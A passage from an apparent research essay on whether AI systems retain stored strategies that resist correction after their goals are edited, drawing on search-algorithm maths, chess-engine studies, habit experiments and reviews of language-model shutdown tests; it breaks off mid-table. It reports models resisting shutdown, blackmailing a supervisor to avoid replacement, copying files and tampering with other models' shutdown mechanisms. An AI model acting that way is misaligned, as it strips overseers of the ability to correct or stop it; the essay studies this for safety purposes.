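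In the bottom row of the table, a prior of zero turns an ordering item into a discarding one. Neural networks normally compute probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so strict discarding is unusual unless the program also cuts off its list of candidates. But in this example, a prior of 0.001 has the same effect as a prior of zero when the search is limited to 10,000 simulations.

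### A penalty for leaving the stored policy

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved a more general result about this search. They showed that the share of visits each action receives approximates the solution to an optimisation problem. Let q be the list of action values found by the search, π the stored probabilities, and y the probabilities the search should end up with. The solution is the y that maximises

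q · y − λ · KL(π, y)

The first part is the average value of acting according to y. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. AlphaZero's search is therefore close to a planner that pursues its goal but pays a penalty for departing from the stored policy. The weight of the penalty is

λ = c · √N / (A + N)

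where A is the number of available actions. With c = 1 and two actions, λ is about 0.26 after 10 simulations, 0.098 after 100, 0.032 after 1,000 and 0.010 after 10,000. For large N it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing the penalty to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many simulations.

This penalty explains only part of the long delay in the example. Suppose the search already had the correct values, 1.0 for accepting and 0.6 for resisting, but still had a prior of only 0.01 on accepting. The exact solution would then give accepting a probability of 36% with the penalty for 10 simulations, 76% with the penalty for 100, and 92% with the penalty for 1,000. The penalty's effect therefore shrinks quickly once the search has found that accepting is better. Most of the delay occurs because the search has not evaluated accepting, so its list of values contains a 0 where there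 should be a 1.0.

Grill and colleagues also tested agents that act, search and learn using the exact solution instead of visit counts. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, their version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, and the two reached similar scores from about 24. They attribute the difference partly to visit counts taking many simulations to reflect a good discovery. They also note that training improves the prior only for actions the search has sampled at least once. If engineers kept training a retargeted system on its own searches, the search might therefore never try an action with a small enough prior, and training would then never raise that prior.

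### Safe moves in Leela Chess Zero

The chess network Leela is a real case of a stored tendency competing with a better plan, although its goal stayed the same throughout. Sandmann and colleagues studied the part of the network that picks a move without any outside search, and read off which move each layer would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer picked the winning move but the final output was a different move. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution sacrifices material, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

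The network did look ahead in these positions. It represented later moves of the winning line, and these representations affected how likely it was to play the right move. But the late layers shifted towards safe play, a preference that suits most chess positions, and this overrode the solution the network had already found. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

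The researchers then ran the full engine, which adds AlphaZero-style search to the network. They also tested a version that took its priors from the second-to-last layer, where the preference for safety had done less damage.

| Search budget, in positions | Puzzles solved with priors from the final layer | Puzzles solved with priors from the layer before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
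| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The 0% arises because the researchers kept only puzzles the network got wrong. The rest of the column is what one would expect from an ordering item. The safety preference delays the search in finding the solution, but searching a few thousand positions overcomes it almost completely.

This is good evidence for the defenders' reply, at least when the system can search extensively. But it is an easier test than the example with a prior of 0.01, because the network still gave the winning move a probability of about 16% in the median puzzle. In chess, the search also has a complete list of legal moves.

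Language models that reason in text have neither advantage. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's training with reinforcement learning for such models, in which the model writes several complete chains of reasoning and training strengthens the ones that reach a correct answer. No tree search passes values back from one chain to correct the next, so a correct chain appears only as often as the model's existing tendencies allow. If the option of accepting a correction came up in 1% of a model's chains, ten independent chains would have about a 10% chance of including it at least once, and a hundred would have about a 63% chance. A single long chain can raise several options and criticise the first, so these figures are too low for a model that does this habitually. But that habit would itself have to survive in situations that trigger the stored strategy.

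### Value errors that further search leaves in place

More search helps much less when the stored item is a mistaken value estimate. *AlphaViT* (2024) gives the standard definition of Q in AlphaZero's search as the total of the values returned for an action divided by its number of visits. Averaging reduces the error when estimates are too high for some positions and too low for others, but not when they are all wrong in the same direction.

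Suppose the estimate is 0.5 too low for every state that follows accepting a correction. Accepting is worth 1.0 but appears to be worth 0.5, so the search chooses resisting, at 0.6. The average for accepting would be 0.5 after ten visits or a million. Extra simulations mostly go to resisting, which makes the wrong choice look better supported. But if the estimate were only 0.3 too low, accepting would appear to be worth 0.7, and the search would still choose it.

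What can correct such an error is an actual outcome. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), when a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result in place of the network's estimate. Let f be the share of simulations after accepting that reach a true outcome under the new goal. The average for accepting is then

0.5 + 0.5 · f

and it exceeds 0.6 once more than a fifth of them do. The chess engine with the new aim of losing, which kept its queen until the end of the game came within reach, had an error of this kind.

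Leela's remaining failures fit the same pattern. Sandmann and colleagues ran the longer search that produces Leela's training targets, examining a median of 861 positions per puzzle. This search preferred the wrong move in only 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of those 49, the network's value estimate rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search rarely visited it.

An office system's new goal determines how far ahead its search must look to reach a true outcome. If the goal gives credit as soon as the engineers are free to proceed, the search can compute that credit one step ahead, without an estimate. If the credit depends on the quality of the company's stock reports over the following months, the search has to stop long before then and rely on its estimate. An estimate from training runs in which interruption meant failure would count against accepting interruption,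 even though the corrected system might do the work better.

### Predictions based on old choices

A stored prediction can also mislead a search without containing any rating of shutdown or correction. The successor representation, which goes back to work by Dayan, makes planning cheaper by storing where the agent can expect to end up. For every pair of states, it records the expected number of future visits to one after starting from the other, with later visits usually counting for less. The value of a state s is then

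V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′, M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ from s, and r(s′) is the reward there. When the goal changes, the agent can put in new rewards and read off new values at once. The trouble is that M counts visits under the old policy.

Take a system that can attend a scheduled review with its engineers or skip it and carry on with routine work. At the review, which can be called state d, the engineers propose a correction and the system either accepts or resists. Under the new goal, accepting is worth 0.9, resisting is worth 0 and routine work is worth 0.2. The old policy never accepted a correction at d. The stored table therefore predicts no visits to the state in which the system has accepted and one visit to the state in which it has resisted. Ignoring discounting, it gives

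V(d) = 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0 = 0

The system skips the review to get 0.2, although it could have got 0.9 by attending. A little experience of accepting would not have prevented this. If the old policy had accepted with probability p, the review would appear to be worth 0.9p, which is less than 0.2 whenever p is below about 22%.

Yet the same system would accept the correction if someone brought it to the review, because from d it only has to compare the states one step ahead, which are worth 0.9 and 0. It avoids the review because its predictions assume it would behave there as it used to.

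Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, found this failure in simulations of an agent in a maze. The agent first learned to reach a reward from two starting points. The researchers then placed a larger reward in a corner that its learned routes led away from, and started the agent there so that it would discover the reward. When returned to one of the original starting points, the agent still headed for the smaller reward. This version of the agent used an up-to-date map of the maze to recompute its table before every decision, so it could handle a new barrier on its route. Its table was wrong only about what the agent itself would do. Russek and colleagues report that no choice of parameters allowed it to pass this test.

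Replay fixed this problem in another version of the agent, which stored individual steps from its past and replayed them between decisions. At each replayed step, it updated its predictions as if it would next take the best action under the current rewards, whatever it had done before. After 10,000 replayed steps, it went to the larger reward without having practised the route. Engineers could use replay in the same way after editing a system's goal.

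How quickly an agent adapts to a changed reward also depends on which part of it uses the successor representation. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* describes simulated agents with a critic, which estimates value, and an actor, which chooses actions. After the researchers swapped the locations of a reward and a punishment, agents adapted fastest if only the critic used the representation. When only the actor used it, 148 of 500 runs ended before the agent reached the new reward 20 times, compared with none when only the critic used it. These agents were still learning, so the results show how fast a tendency fades but not whether it would survive in a fixed network.

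### A default policy that biases every new plan

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, proposed a way for the brain to reuse stored predictions without this failure. Their agent has a default policy, a set of probabilities for what it does at each step unless it has reason to do otherwise. When it plans, it may choose different probabilities, but it pays a control cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the chosen policy from the default. With this cost included, the best values for any set of goals follow from one equation,

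exp(v) = M · P · exp(r)

Here r lists the rewards at the possible end states, v lists the values of the other states, and P holds the probabilities of moving from those states to each end state under the default policy. M is a stored table of how close the other states are to one another under the default policy. Giving the agent a new goal changes only r, so this setup is a mathematical model of retargeting.

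The method works well in many cases. In a decision tree with seven levels and random costs, Piray and Daw's agent came close to the lowest possible average cost. It also solved a type of task that the successor representation fails at, with several different defaults, including one learned for the old goal. The default only biases the plan towards itself, and a large enough difference in reward overrides that bias.

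The pull is present under every goal, however, because the default is part of both M and P. In the review example, suppose the default policy accepts a correction with probability 0.01. The equation gives

v(d) = ln(0.01 × e^0.9 + 0.99 × e^0) ≈ 0.014

which is still far below the 0.2 for routine work. The best policy multiplies each default probability by the exponential of the option's value and then rescales the results to add up to one. At the review, the agent would therefore accept only about 2% of the time. The successor-representation agent would have accepted once it was there, whereas here the default continues to act at the last step.

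Making the control cost less important, or equivalently making all the rewards larger, weakens the bias.

| Default probability of accepting | Weight of the control cost | Value of attending the review | Probability of accepting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 99% |
| 0 | 1 or 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

These figures are illustrative, and Piray and Daw intended their model as an account of the brain, so it does not show that trained AI systems plan this way. The model does quantify the bias, though. If an action's default probability is p, the control cost of choosing it with certainty is ln(1 / p) times the weight on that cost. With a weight of 1, the control cost is 0.7 for a default probability of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.1 and 4.6 for 0.01.

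The corresponding penalty in AlphaZero's search shrinks as simulations accumulate, but in Piray and Daw's model it does not, because it is part of the problem that the agent solves exactly. A retargeted system of this kind would still lean towards its old behaviour even with unlimited time to think. If its default never included accepting, the penalty would be infinite, and no reward that engineers wrote into the new goal could outweigh it.

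## Whether stored strategies have to oppose correction

The examples so far assumed that training had left the system inclined to resist correction. If training left it inclined to accept correction, the same arithmetic works in the engineers' favour. With a prior of 0.99 on accepting a correction and 0.01 on resisting it, the AlphaZero-style search in the earlier example would choose accepting in the first simulation and would not try resisting for about 10,000 simulations. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, published by Wentworth and David Lorell in January 2025, gives a reason to expect training to store some strategies that favour accepting correction.

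### The cake and the restaurant

Their first example is a person whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, this person loses nothing they care about. Suppose they have run out of cocoa powder and must first buy some. Melting the oven or breaking the eggs on the way to the supermarket would be a serious mistake, because the cake still needs both. So buying cocoa, unlike baking the cake, comes with an unstated condition that the baker not make the other steps much harder.

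In the second example, a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success gets an order for the same cake. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he or she should spare any ingredients and tools that other dishes might need. Other chefs work in the same kitchen, so after using some eggs, the chef should put the rest back where the others will look for them or tell them where the eggs are. The subgoals of shared work therefore include being predictable and open about what one is doing.

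Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every job in a restaurant. A chef who cared only about baking one cake might take as much of all three as possible at the start, while a chef baking it for the restaurant's sake would leave them free for colleagues and might even clear a counter for someone else.

Wentworth and Lorell thought this sounded a lot like corrigibility, and they suggested going further by dropping the final goal, so that all of the AI system's goals would be of the same kind as subgoals. Such a system would avoid obstructing convergent subgoals anywhere in the world, so it would mostly stay out of the way of people's goals, whatever they were.

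The argument matters here even if nobody builds that system. A general-purpose search spends most of its runs on subproblems. If these runs regularly took each other's computing time or overwrote each other's files, the system would plan badly and therefore score badly in training. Restraint, like acquiring resources, helps with most tasks, so training could store it too.

### Harms's objections and Wentworth's answer

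Max Harms, who advocates purely deferential AI systems, objected in the comments. He agreed that a planner has to be able to stop and change its own subprocesses, since a subprocess that gathers money could otherwise ruin whatever the money was for. But he pointed out that the chefs all share one aim. Two agents who know they share an aim will coordinate and keep each other informed anyway, he argued, so the example can be explained without the idea of a subgoal.

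Harms also found it unsurprising that an agent would build obedient limbs. He thought the important question was whether people can build an AI system that remains as obedient as a limb when it is vastly more powerful than whoever supervises it. He asked why the story had no restaurant owner. A subprocess that lets its parent stop it may not let outsiders stop it, and the parent may not let them either.

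He predicted that a system with only convergent subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything. If the system had money, he saw no reason why it would let him spend it instead of learning to guard it.

Wentworth replied that Harms was picturing subagents, whereas the idea was about subgoals. He described each subgoal as an optimization problem with constraints that rule out interfering with other subgoals. He hoped for convergence mainly in these constraints, with roughly the same ones appearing in many subgoals of many final goals. A system that obeyed them might still build many batteries and computers, but it would do so without disrupting other plans and would leave what it built available for them.

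This deals with the batteries by definition, because a system that converts everything has broken the constraints. It doesn't establish that a trained system would have those constraints. Wentworth called his account a "hand-wavy mental picture", and the essay proposes experiments but doesn't report any.

Harms then restated the idea in terms that help distinguish stored restraint from restraint the system works out afresh. A planner can forward-check, tracing each action to see whether it conflicts with the final goal, or it can make only local, reversible changes while working on a subgoal, without checking the final goal each time. Forward-checking requires a lot of computation when several subgoals run in parallel. With ten subgoals and ten candidate plans for each, there are 10 billion combinations to check. If every plan already obeys constraints that prevent interference, the planner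 can consider the 100 plans separately. Wentworth confirmed that this was what he meant.

Unlike forward-checking, stored constraints do not adapt when engineers edit the goal input. They also use less computation, so the argument about saving computation supports storing restraint as much as storing a habit of gathering resources.

Harms questioned how often such constraints would appear. He expected forward-checking to be more common in simple settings, and he thought constraints were usually either too brittle or too crippling. For example, it is hard to word "Keep your actions reversible" so that it allows normal work without leaving loopholes. He preferred a rough sense of how reversible actions normally are and a habit of stopping to ask the person in charge when something looks unusual, but a system that only obeys constraints may have nobody to ask.

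### Whose subgoals the restraint protects

A stored rule against obstructing other subgoals can itself count against correction. One commenter pointed out that restaurants sometimes close for renovation. The head chef who decides to close makes every other chef's subgoals impossible for a while, even though the renovation is good for the restaurant. Similarly, when engineers take an AI stock-management system offline to correct it, its reports stop and its database connections lapse, so the rule would favour keeping the system running. But finishing the correction is also a subgoal, and the same rule would favour letting the engineers do it. Whether the rule supports correction therefore depends on whose subgoals it covers.

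Wanting to avoid obstructing others does not settle who counts as "others". Another commenter described a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The rest of the group saw no harm in it because no other people were within hundreds of metres, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons. Someone replied that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

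Restraint may also depend on how much each subgoal matters. Another commenter suggested that the baker spares the eggs only because no single subgoal is important enough to override the others. Staying in operation could be an exception, since nearly all of a system's other subgoals depend on it.

One participant in the discussion proposed prices as an alternative to fixed constraints. A planner with too many decisions to optimize jointly could set internal prices for things such as iron ore and robot-hours, and keep adjusting them. Suppose a server has two free hours, and three jobs worth 10, 6 and 2 to the overall goal each need one hour. At a price of 4 per hour, the first two jobs run and the third does not, and no inner call needs information about the others.

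The right price depends on the goal, however. Suppose a deferential goal makes an inspection by the engineers worth 30, and the inspection needs both hours. The price should now be between 10 and 15 per hour, so that the inspection goes ahead instead of the old jobs. If training stored the price of 4, the jobs worth 10 and 6 would still qualify for server time. A planner that recalculated its prices after the goal changed would avoid this. Wentworth accepted the market version and said he did not particularly expect hard constraints. He expected different goals to favour similar ways of dividing up property rights in that version. However, a system can respect property rights and still treat the server as its own.

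tailcalled, who had earlier linked convergent subgoals to general intelligence, thought the whole argument broke down in law enforcement and warfare. Every subgoal must then withstand an opponent, and the measures that achieve this are rarely gentle. A similar problem arises when someone cuts off a system's access, because that person could be an intruder or an operator. A system that had learned to keep a service running under attack might have stored a defence that makes no distinction between them.

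A constraint against damaging other people's tools would stop a system from disabling its shutdown button, but it also might not stop the system from talking the operator out of pressing it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes points out that either tactic can prevent a shutdown. He groups Wentworth and Lorell's idea with proposals to limit an AI system's impact, and objects that such proposals can't separate good advice from manipulation, since both can change what a person wants.

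### Whom a stored habit of deference obeys

The distinction between managed and unmanaged agency helps with Harms's question about the owner. A process is managed to the extent that another process limits what it may do and can stop or modify it without its consent, and unmanaged to the extent that nothing else has this power over it. An inner call is managed, because its caller sets its goal and can cancel it. The outermost call has no caller inside the system, so only the operators can manage it, and only if the system does not prevent them.

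Suppose training has given the stock-management system a subroutine that renews its database password and always stops when its caller signals it to. Operators now instruct the outermost call to shut the system down.

If the outermost call still has its old goal, it treats the instruction only as a threat to the month's reports. It may cancel the password renewal, and the subroutine will stop at once, but the outermost call can then use the computing time to copy the system's files. The subroutine's habit of stopping when its task is cancelled does not make the outermost call obey the operators. If the outermost call has a deferential goal and decides to shut down, the same habit helps, because the subroutine will not keep renewing a password that the operators have revoked.

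| Decision of the outermost call | Subroutines stop on their caller's order | Subroutines continue until their job is done |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the shutdown | The whole system stops promptly | Some may restore access or restart programs |
| Resist the shutdown | All of them can switch to resisting | Some stay busy with their old jobs |

Obedient subroutines therefore make the system better at carrying out whatever the outermost call decides. They remove one source of resistance to correction, but they can't fix a bad decision by the outermost call. If a stored tendency to propose copying leads that call to copy the system's files despite its new goal, the subroutines will help.

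If the same search runs at every level, the habit of stopping when cancelled might extend to the outermost call, depending on what training stored. It could extend if the system learned to stop when the source of its current task cancels it, since operators or users normally supply the overall task. But if the system learned to stop only when the calling process sends a cancellation, the rule would not apply, because the outermost call has no calling process. Both rules would produce the same behavior in training if nobody ever cancelled a whole task.

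Retargeting complicates the second rule because engineers edit the goal input directly instead of sending the system a task in the usual way. If an automatic scheduler assigned all the system's work in training, the system might still treat the scheduler as the source of its tasks. It would then give less weight to an order from the engineers to stop than to a routine message from the scheduler to resume work.

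### Training that would store restraint or deference

Wentworth and Lorell suggested training a system alongside many copies of itself, or other systems, on shared goals in a fairly general environment. This would reward leaving resources free and making actions easy to follow. But if the partners are always copies with the same goal, the system may learn to cooperate with copies but not with people who want to stop them all. Including human partners, and sometimes letting them cancel work the system would otherwise finish, would address this problem more directly.

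Training can also push the other way. *The AI alignment problem* argues that no agent can keep its entire tree of goals in mind, so it has to forget many of the higher goals to act. Someone who wants to become a lawyer for its own sake will probably do better at it than someone who sees it only as a step towards something else. This pressure is strongest if developers score each subtask separately, because an inner call can then get a full score even if it spoils the rest of the task, whereas scoring only the finished task penalizes that damage.

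*Simplifying Corrigibility* proposes using "corrigibility" only to mean not resisting shutdown, and argues that almost everything else people want from corrigibility is compatible with how goal-directed systems naturally behave. The kinds of restraint that training might store differ in much the same way, since being predictable and leaving shared tools intact help a system finish ordinary work, while accepting a shutdown usually ends that work.

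| Stored content | Effect under a deferential goal | Training that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner calls stop when their caller cancels them | Helps once the outermost call has accepted correction | Plans often change midway, and leftover work lowers the score |
| The search stops when the source of its task cancels it | Helps at every level, if operators count as the source | People cancel whole tasks, and prompt stopping scores well |
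| Leave resources free and make actions easy to follow | Usually helps, because operators can see and undo more | Shared work with people whose plans the system can't predict |
| Protect the system's own subgoals from interruption | Hinders | Interruptions are accidents, and only finished work counts |
| Defend access against anyone who removes it | Hinders | Attackers remove access, but operators never do |

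Ordinary training on complex tasks is most likely to store a strategy for stopping subprocesses, since any planner that revises its plans benefits from it. A strategy for stopping the system itself would be more useful for correction, but training is unlikely to store one unless developers deliberately include cancelled tasks. Without such tasks, a system could become very good at stopping its own subprocesses but have no practice at stopping itself.

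## Behavioural tests for stored self-protection, and results from language models

An engineer who has to correct a system needs to know which strategies, if any, its training stored. Psychologists ask a similar question when they study whether an animal does something for the sake of the result or out of habit. Their method also works for AI systems, with some changes.

### Habit and goal-directed action

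Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired eating the pellets with illness. The rats pressed less afterwards, although pressing had never made them ill, so they had evidently been pressing to get the pellets. Adams (1982) found that rats with much more practice kept pressing at the same rate even after they stopped wanting the pellets. Many psychologists concluded that after long practice the lever triggers the press directly, whether or not the rat wants the pellet.

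Experimenters usually deliver no pellets during such a test. Otherwise, a rat that pressed out of habit could receive a pellet it now dislikes and learn to stop, and the experimenters would mistake this new learning for evidence that the rat had been pressing to get pellets.

*Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) lists two standard tests. One makes the outcome worthless, and the other changes the link between the action and the outcome. In the second test, pellets might arrive just as often when the rat does nothing, so a rat that presses to get pellets would have no reason to continue.

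Habits also form more easily when the reward depends only loosely on how much the animal does. If a lever delivers food at most once in each interval of random length, pressing twice as fast earns hardly any more food. Rats trained this way change their behaviour less when the value of the food changes. AI training in which a means is always useful has a similar weakness, because nobody can tell from the system's score whether its behaviour depends on the result.

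A stored strategy can be more flexible than a rat's habit, which links a situation to a movement. For example, a search with a stored value estimate that favours spare copies may plan carefully to make one. The tests still apply, because they measure whether the behaviour depends on the current goal, however sophisticated the planning is.

### Four tests for an AI system

In the earlier example, a stock-management system copies its files to another server before maintenance. Engineers can first test this behaviour by replacing the system's goal with a deferential one and checking whether the copying continues. Replacing one ordinary job with another would reveal little, because staying in operation helps with both. The engineers should freeze the system's parameters during the test, for the same reason that experimenters withhold the pellets. They also need separate evidence that the system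 understands the new goal.

A second test keeps the old goal but makes the system's survival irrelevant to it. The engineers could show the system that another program will finish the stock report equally well, so the report will arrive on Friday whether or not the system is still running.

The engineers can go further and make resistance set back the system's current goal. For example, copying the files could use up computing time that the report needs, so a system that makes the copy will miss the deadline. The setback has to be to the current goal, because a threat of punishment would add a new reason to behave well, and the engineers would learn less about the old reason for copying.

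Finally, they can vary how long the system thinks before it acts. More thinking should weaken a stored prior, as in the AlphaZero-style example, but might not correct a mistaken value estimate. If copying is a re-derived subgoal, more thinking could make resistance more common, because a system with little time may not work out that maintenance threatens its report.

| Origin of the copying | Deferential goal | Survival irrelevant to the goal | Copying harms the goal | More time to think |
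|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derived subgoal | Stops | Stops | Stops | Steady or more common, if copying serves the goal |
| Final goal of continuing to exist | Stops only if the change replaces that goal | Continues | Continues, unless the cost is too high | Steady or more effective |
| Imitation of human text | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | No clear direction |
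| Stored strategy | May continue | Stops if training stored a condition about need | May continue, especially if the harm comes late | Rarer for a proposal tendency, possibly steady for a value estimate |

The predictions for a stored strategy are the least definite because they depend on what training stored. For example, a rule like the one that may explain the Sokoban agent's loops could pass the second test and still produce the same behaviour when the goal changes.

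A combination of results would be stronger evidence than any single one. The copying might continue under a deferential goal that the system has been shown to understand, continue when the engineers reword the maintenance notice, and become rarer when the system has longer to think. If the system were re-deriving the copying as a subgoal, it should stop copying under the deferential goal. If it were imitating, the copying would probably stop after many rewordings. If survival were its final goal, it would have no reason to copy less after more thought.

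Testers normally change a language model's goal by changing its prompt, but this changes the goal input only if the model takes its overall goal from the prompt. If training has given the model some other overall goal, the new prompt is just more information about its situation.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known shutdown experiments, run by the AI safety organisation Palisade Research. Palisade asked 13 language models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command to receive each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The most capable models in the set, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

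Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when Palisade said that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when Palisade said that this took priority over any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade tried the instruction both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the setup text a model receives before the user writes anything, which may explain the difference.

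In July 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the same kind of environment at Rohin Shah's suggestion. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* uses a stricter measure, which counts a model as complying only if its next action is to run the command that shuts it down. A model that first tries to save its answers therefore fails, even if it then shuts down. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

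| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says in advance to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| The user says that shutdown takes precedence and that the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and the user says that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

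The last row is close to the second test. The model had already finished the task, so shutdown no longer interfered with its goal, and resistance disappeared even though the instructions were no clearer. The two rows above it resemble a change of goal, because the user ranks accepting shutdown above the maths. The models o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions and when the shutdown came after the task, in 500 runs each.

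These results fit a re-derived subgoal well, since resistance appeared only when shutdown threatened the task. They count against a strong final goal of survival, which should have produced the clearest resistance when the user threatened to wipe the model. Palisade's researchers attributed the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks.

They are weaker evidence against a stored proposal tendency. The clarified instructions specified which command to run, so they supplied the option that such a tendency might have kept the search from considering. A better test would describe the deferential goal in general terms and leave the model to work out what it requires. In the discussion below the analysis, one commenter guessed that telling the models their real goal was to obey the user's intent would not stop the resistance. One of the investigators agreed, but thought this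 was because the model didn't know the user's intent in such a strange situation.

Gemini's written reasoning partly supports the investigator. In 33% of the runs where it had no advance instructions and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It failed less often when the user had told it to comply, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. A model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle to get around may have no goal concerning its own survival. A model might also comply because it infers that the threat may be fake.

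A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted in 0.1% of runs would have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting.

Google DeepMind's investigator distinguished two forms of instrumental convergence. In the "narrow" form, a model avoids shutdown because of its current task. In the "general" form, reinforcement learning has left the model inclined to preserve itself given the choice. The general form is close to what a stored strategy would produce, but the investigator no longer considered Palisade's case evidence for it.

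The other commenter thought the distinction mattered little for risk, because if nearly every goal leads a model to work out each time that shutdown is bad, models will resist in nearly every session without having stored anything. The investigator replied that people could then prevent much of the danger by stating the right goals and constraints in each session. Stored strategies would weaken that reply, since stating a new goal would not remove them. A third commenter suggested creating the conflict with a drive added by fine-tuning instead of a task in the prompt. That would come closer to testing the hypothesis, and the investigator expected it to produce stronger resistance.

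Thorstad adds that the experiments involve a single kind of task and no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after Palisade added instructions came from one of the 13 models. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The models are also several generations old.

### Threats of replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad describes it, a Claude 4 model read fictional company emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

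Anthropic varied whether the company's aims conflicted with the model's stated goal and whether the company planned to replace the model. Some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, without any conflict over goals, even when the emails said that the replacement would share their goal. A model that cared only about that goal would lose little by being replaced. Unlike the maths experiments, this result is therefore evidence that a re-derived subgoal is not the whole explanation. Warnings against harmful behaviour also failed to stop it.

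Other features of the scenario could also explain the result. Within a few messages, the emails presented a threat, a deadline and a secret that would stop the threat, as a short story might. A model might also have predicted that its successor could pursue the goal less well than it did, in which case its own survival would still be useful.

Independent researchers later reran the scenarios on five newer models, with several different goals and with no goal. The choice of goal made little difference. A stored strategy could explain this result, but so could a re-derived subgoal, because staying in operation helps a system pursue each of the stated goals, such as promoting global cooperation or individual autonomy. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never took the harmful action in these reruns, while Gemini 3.0 Pro took it most often. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues,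 2026) describes other failures in newer models, such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so the disappearance of blackmail in some models doesn't mean that they behave well in general.

Migliarini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to measure a preference for survival without asking about it directly. They had models decide whether a company should replace its current AI system with a candidate. Each model decided once as the current system and once as the candidate (*Existential Indifference*, 2026). Migliarini and colleagues counted it as self-preservation if a model exaggerated the costs of switching as the current system but dismissed the same costs as the candidate.

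Of the 23 models tested, most of those with instruction training showed this bias more than 40% of the time. Comparison with a neutral observer's judgement showed that ordinary caution about upgrades did not explain all of it. In a version of the cost test, the bias persisted when keeping the current system created an explicit security risk. Models invented objections most readily when the proposed replacement was only slightly better, and the bias fell considerably when they had longer to reason.

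This result looks more like a stored tendency than any other published result. A stored preference should have the most influence when the options are nearly equal, and more thinking should weaken it if the search can work out what the upgrade would do. But the bias also fell when the prompt presented the model's identity as continuing after the upgrade. A final goal of survival could explain that, since a system that survives in its successor has less to lose. Imitation is also possible, because people whose jobs are at risk often exaggerate the downsides of change, and training text must contain many examples.

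The pattern extends to cases where the model's own survival is not at stake. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reviews findings that models protect other models from shutdown by inflating the other models' scores, tampering with shutdown mechanisms or copying their weights, often with no explicit incentive. This behaviour is hard to explain by a final goal of the model's own survival or by an ordinary task. It could come from a stored value estimate that rates the shutdown of any AI system as a bad outcome, or from imitation of human loyalty.

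Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour outside the laboratory.

### Stop requests during ordinary work

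Tests are somewhat less artificial when they start from real work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of AI agents at work, added a message telling the agent to stop, and observed what a model did next. The recordings came from two sets of programming and command-line tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and AI assistants. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points in each recording. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

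The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model failed to stop. The last column shows the results when Biyani and colleagues ran the Terminal-Bench tests without any way of checking who had sent the request.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
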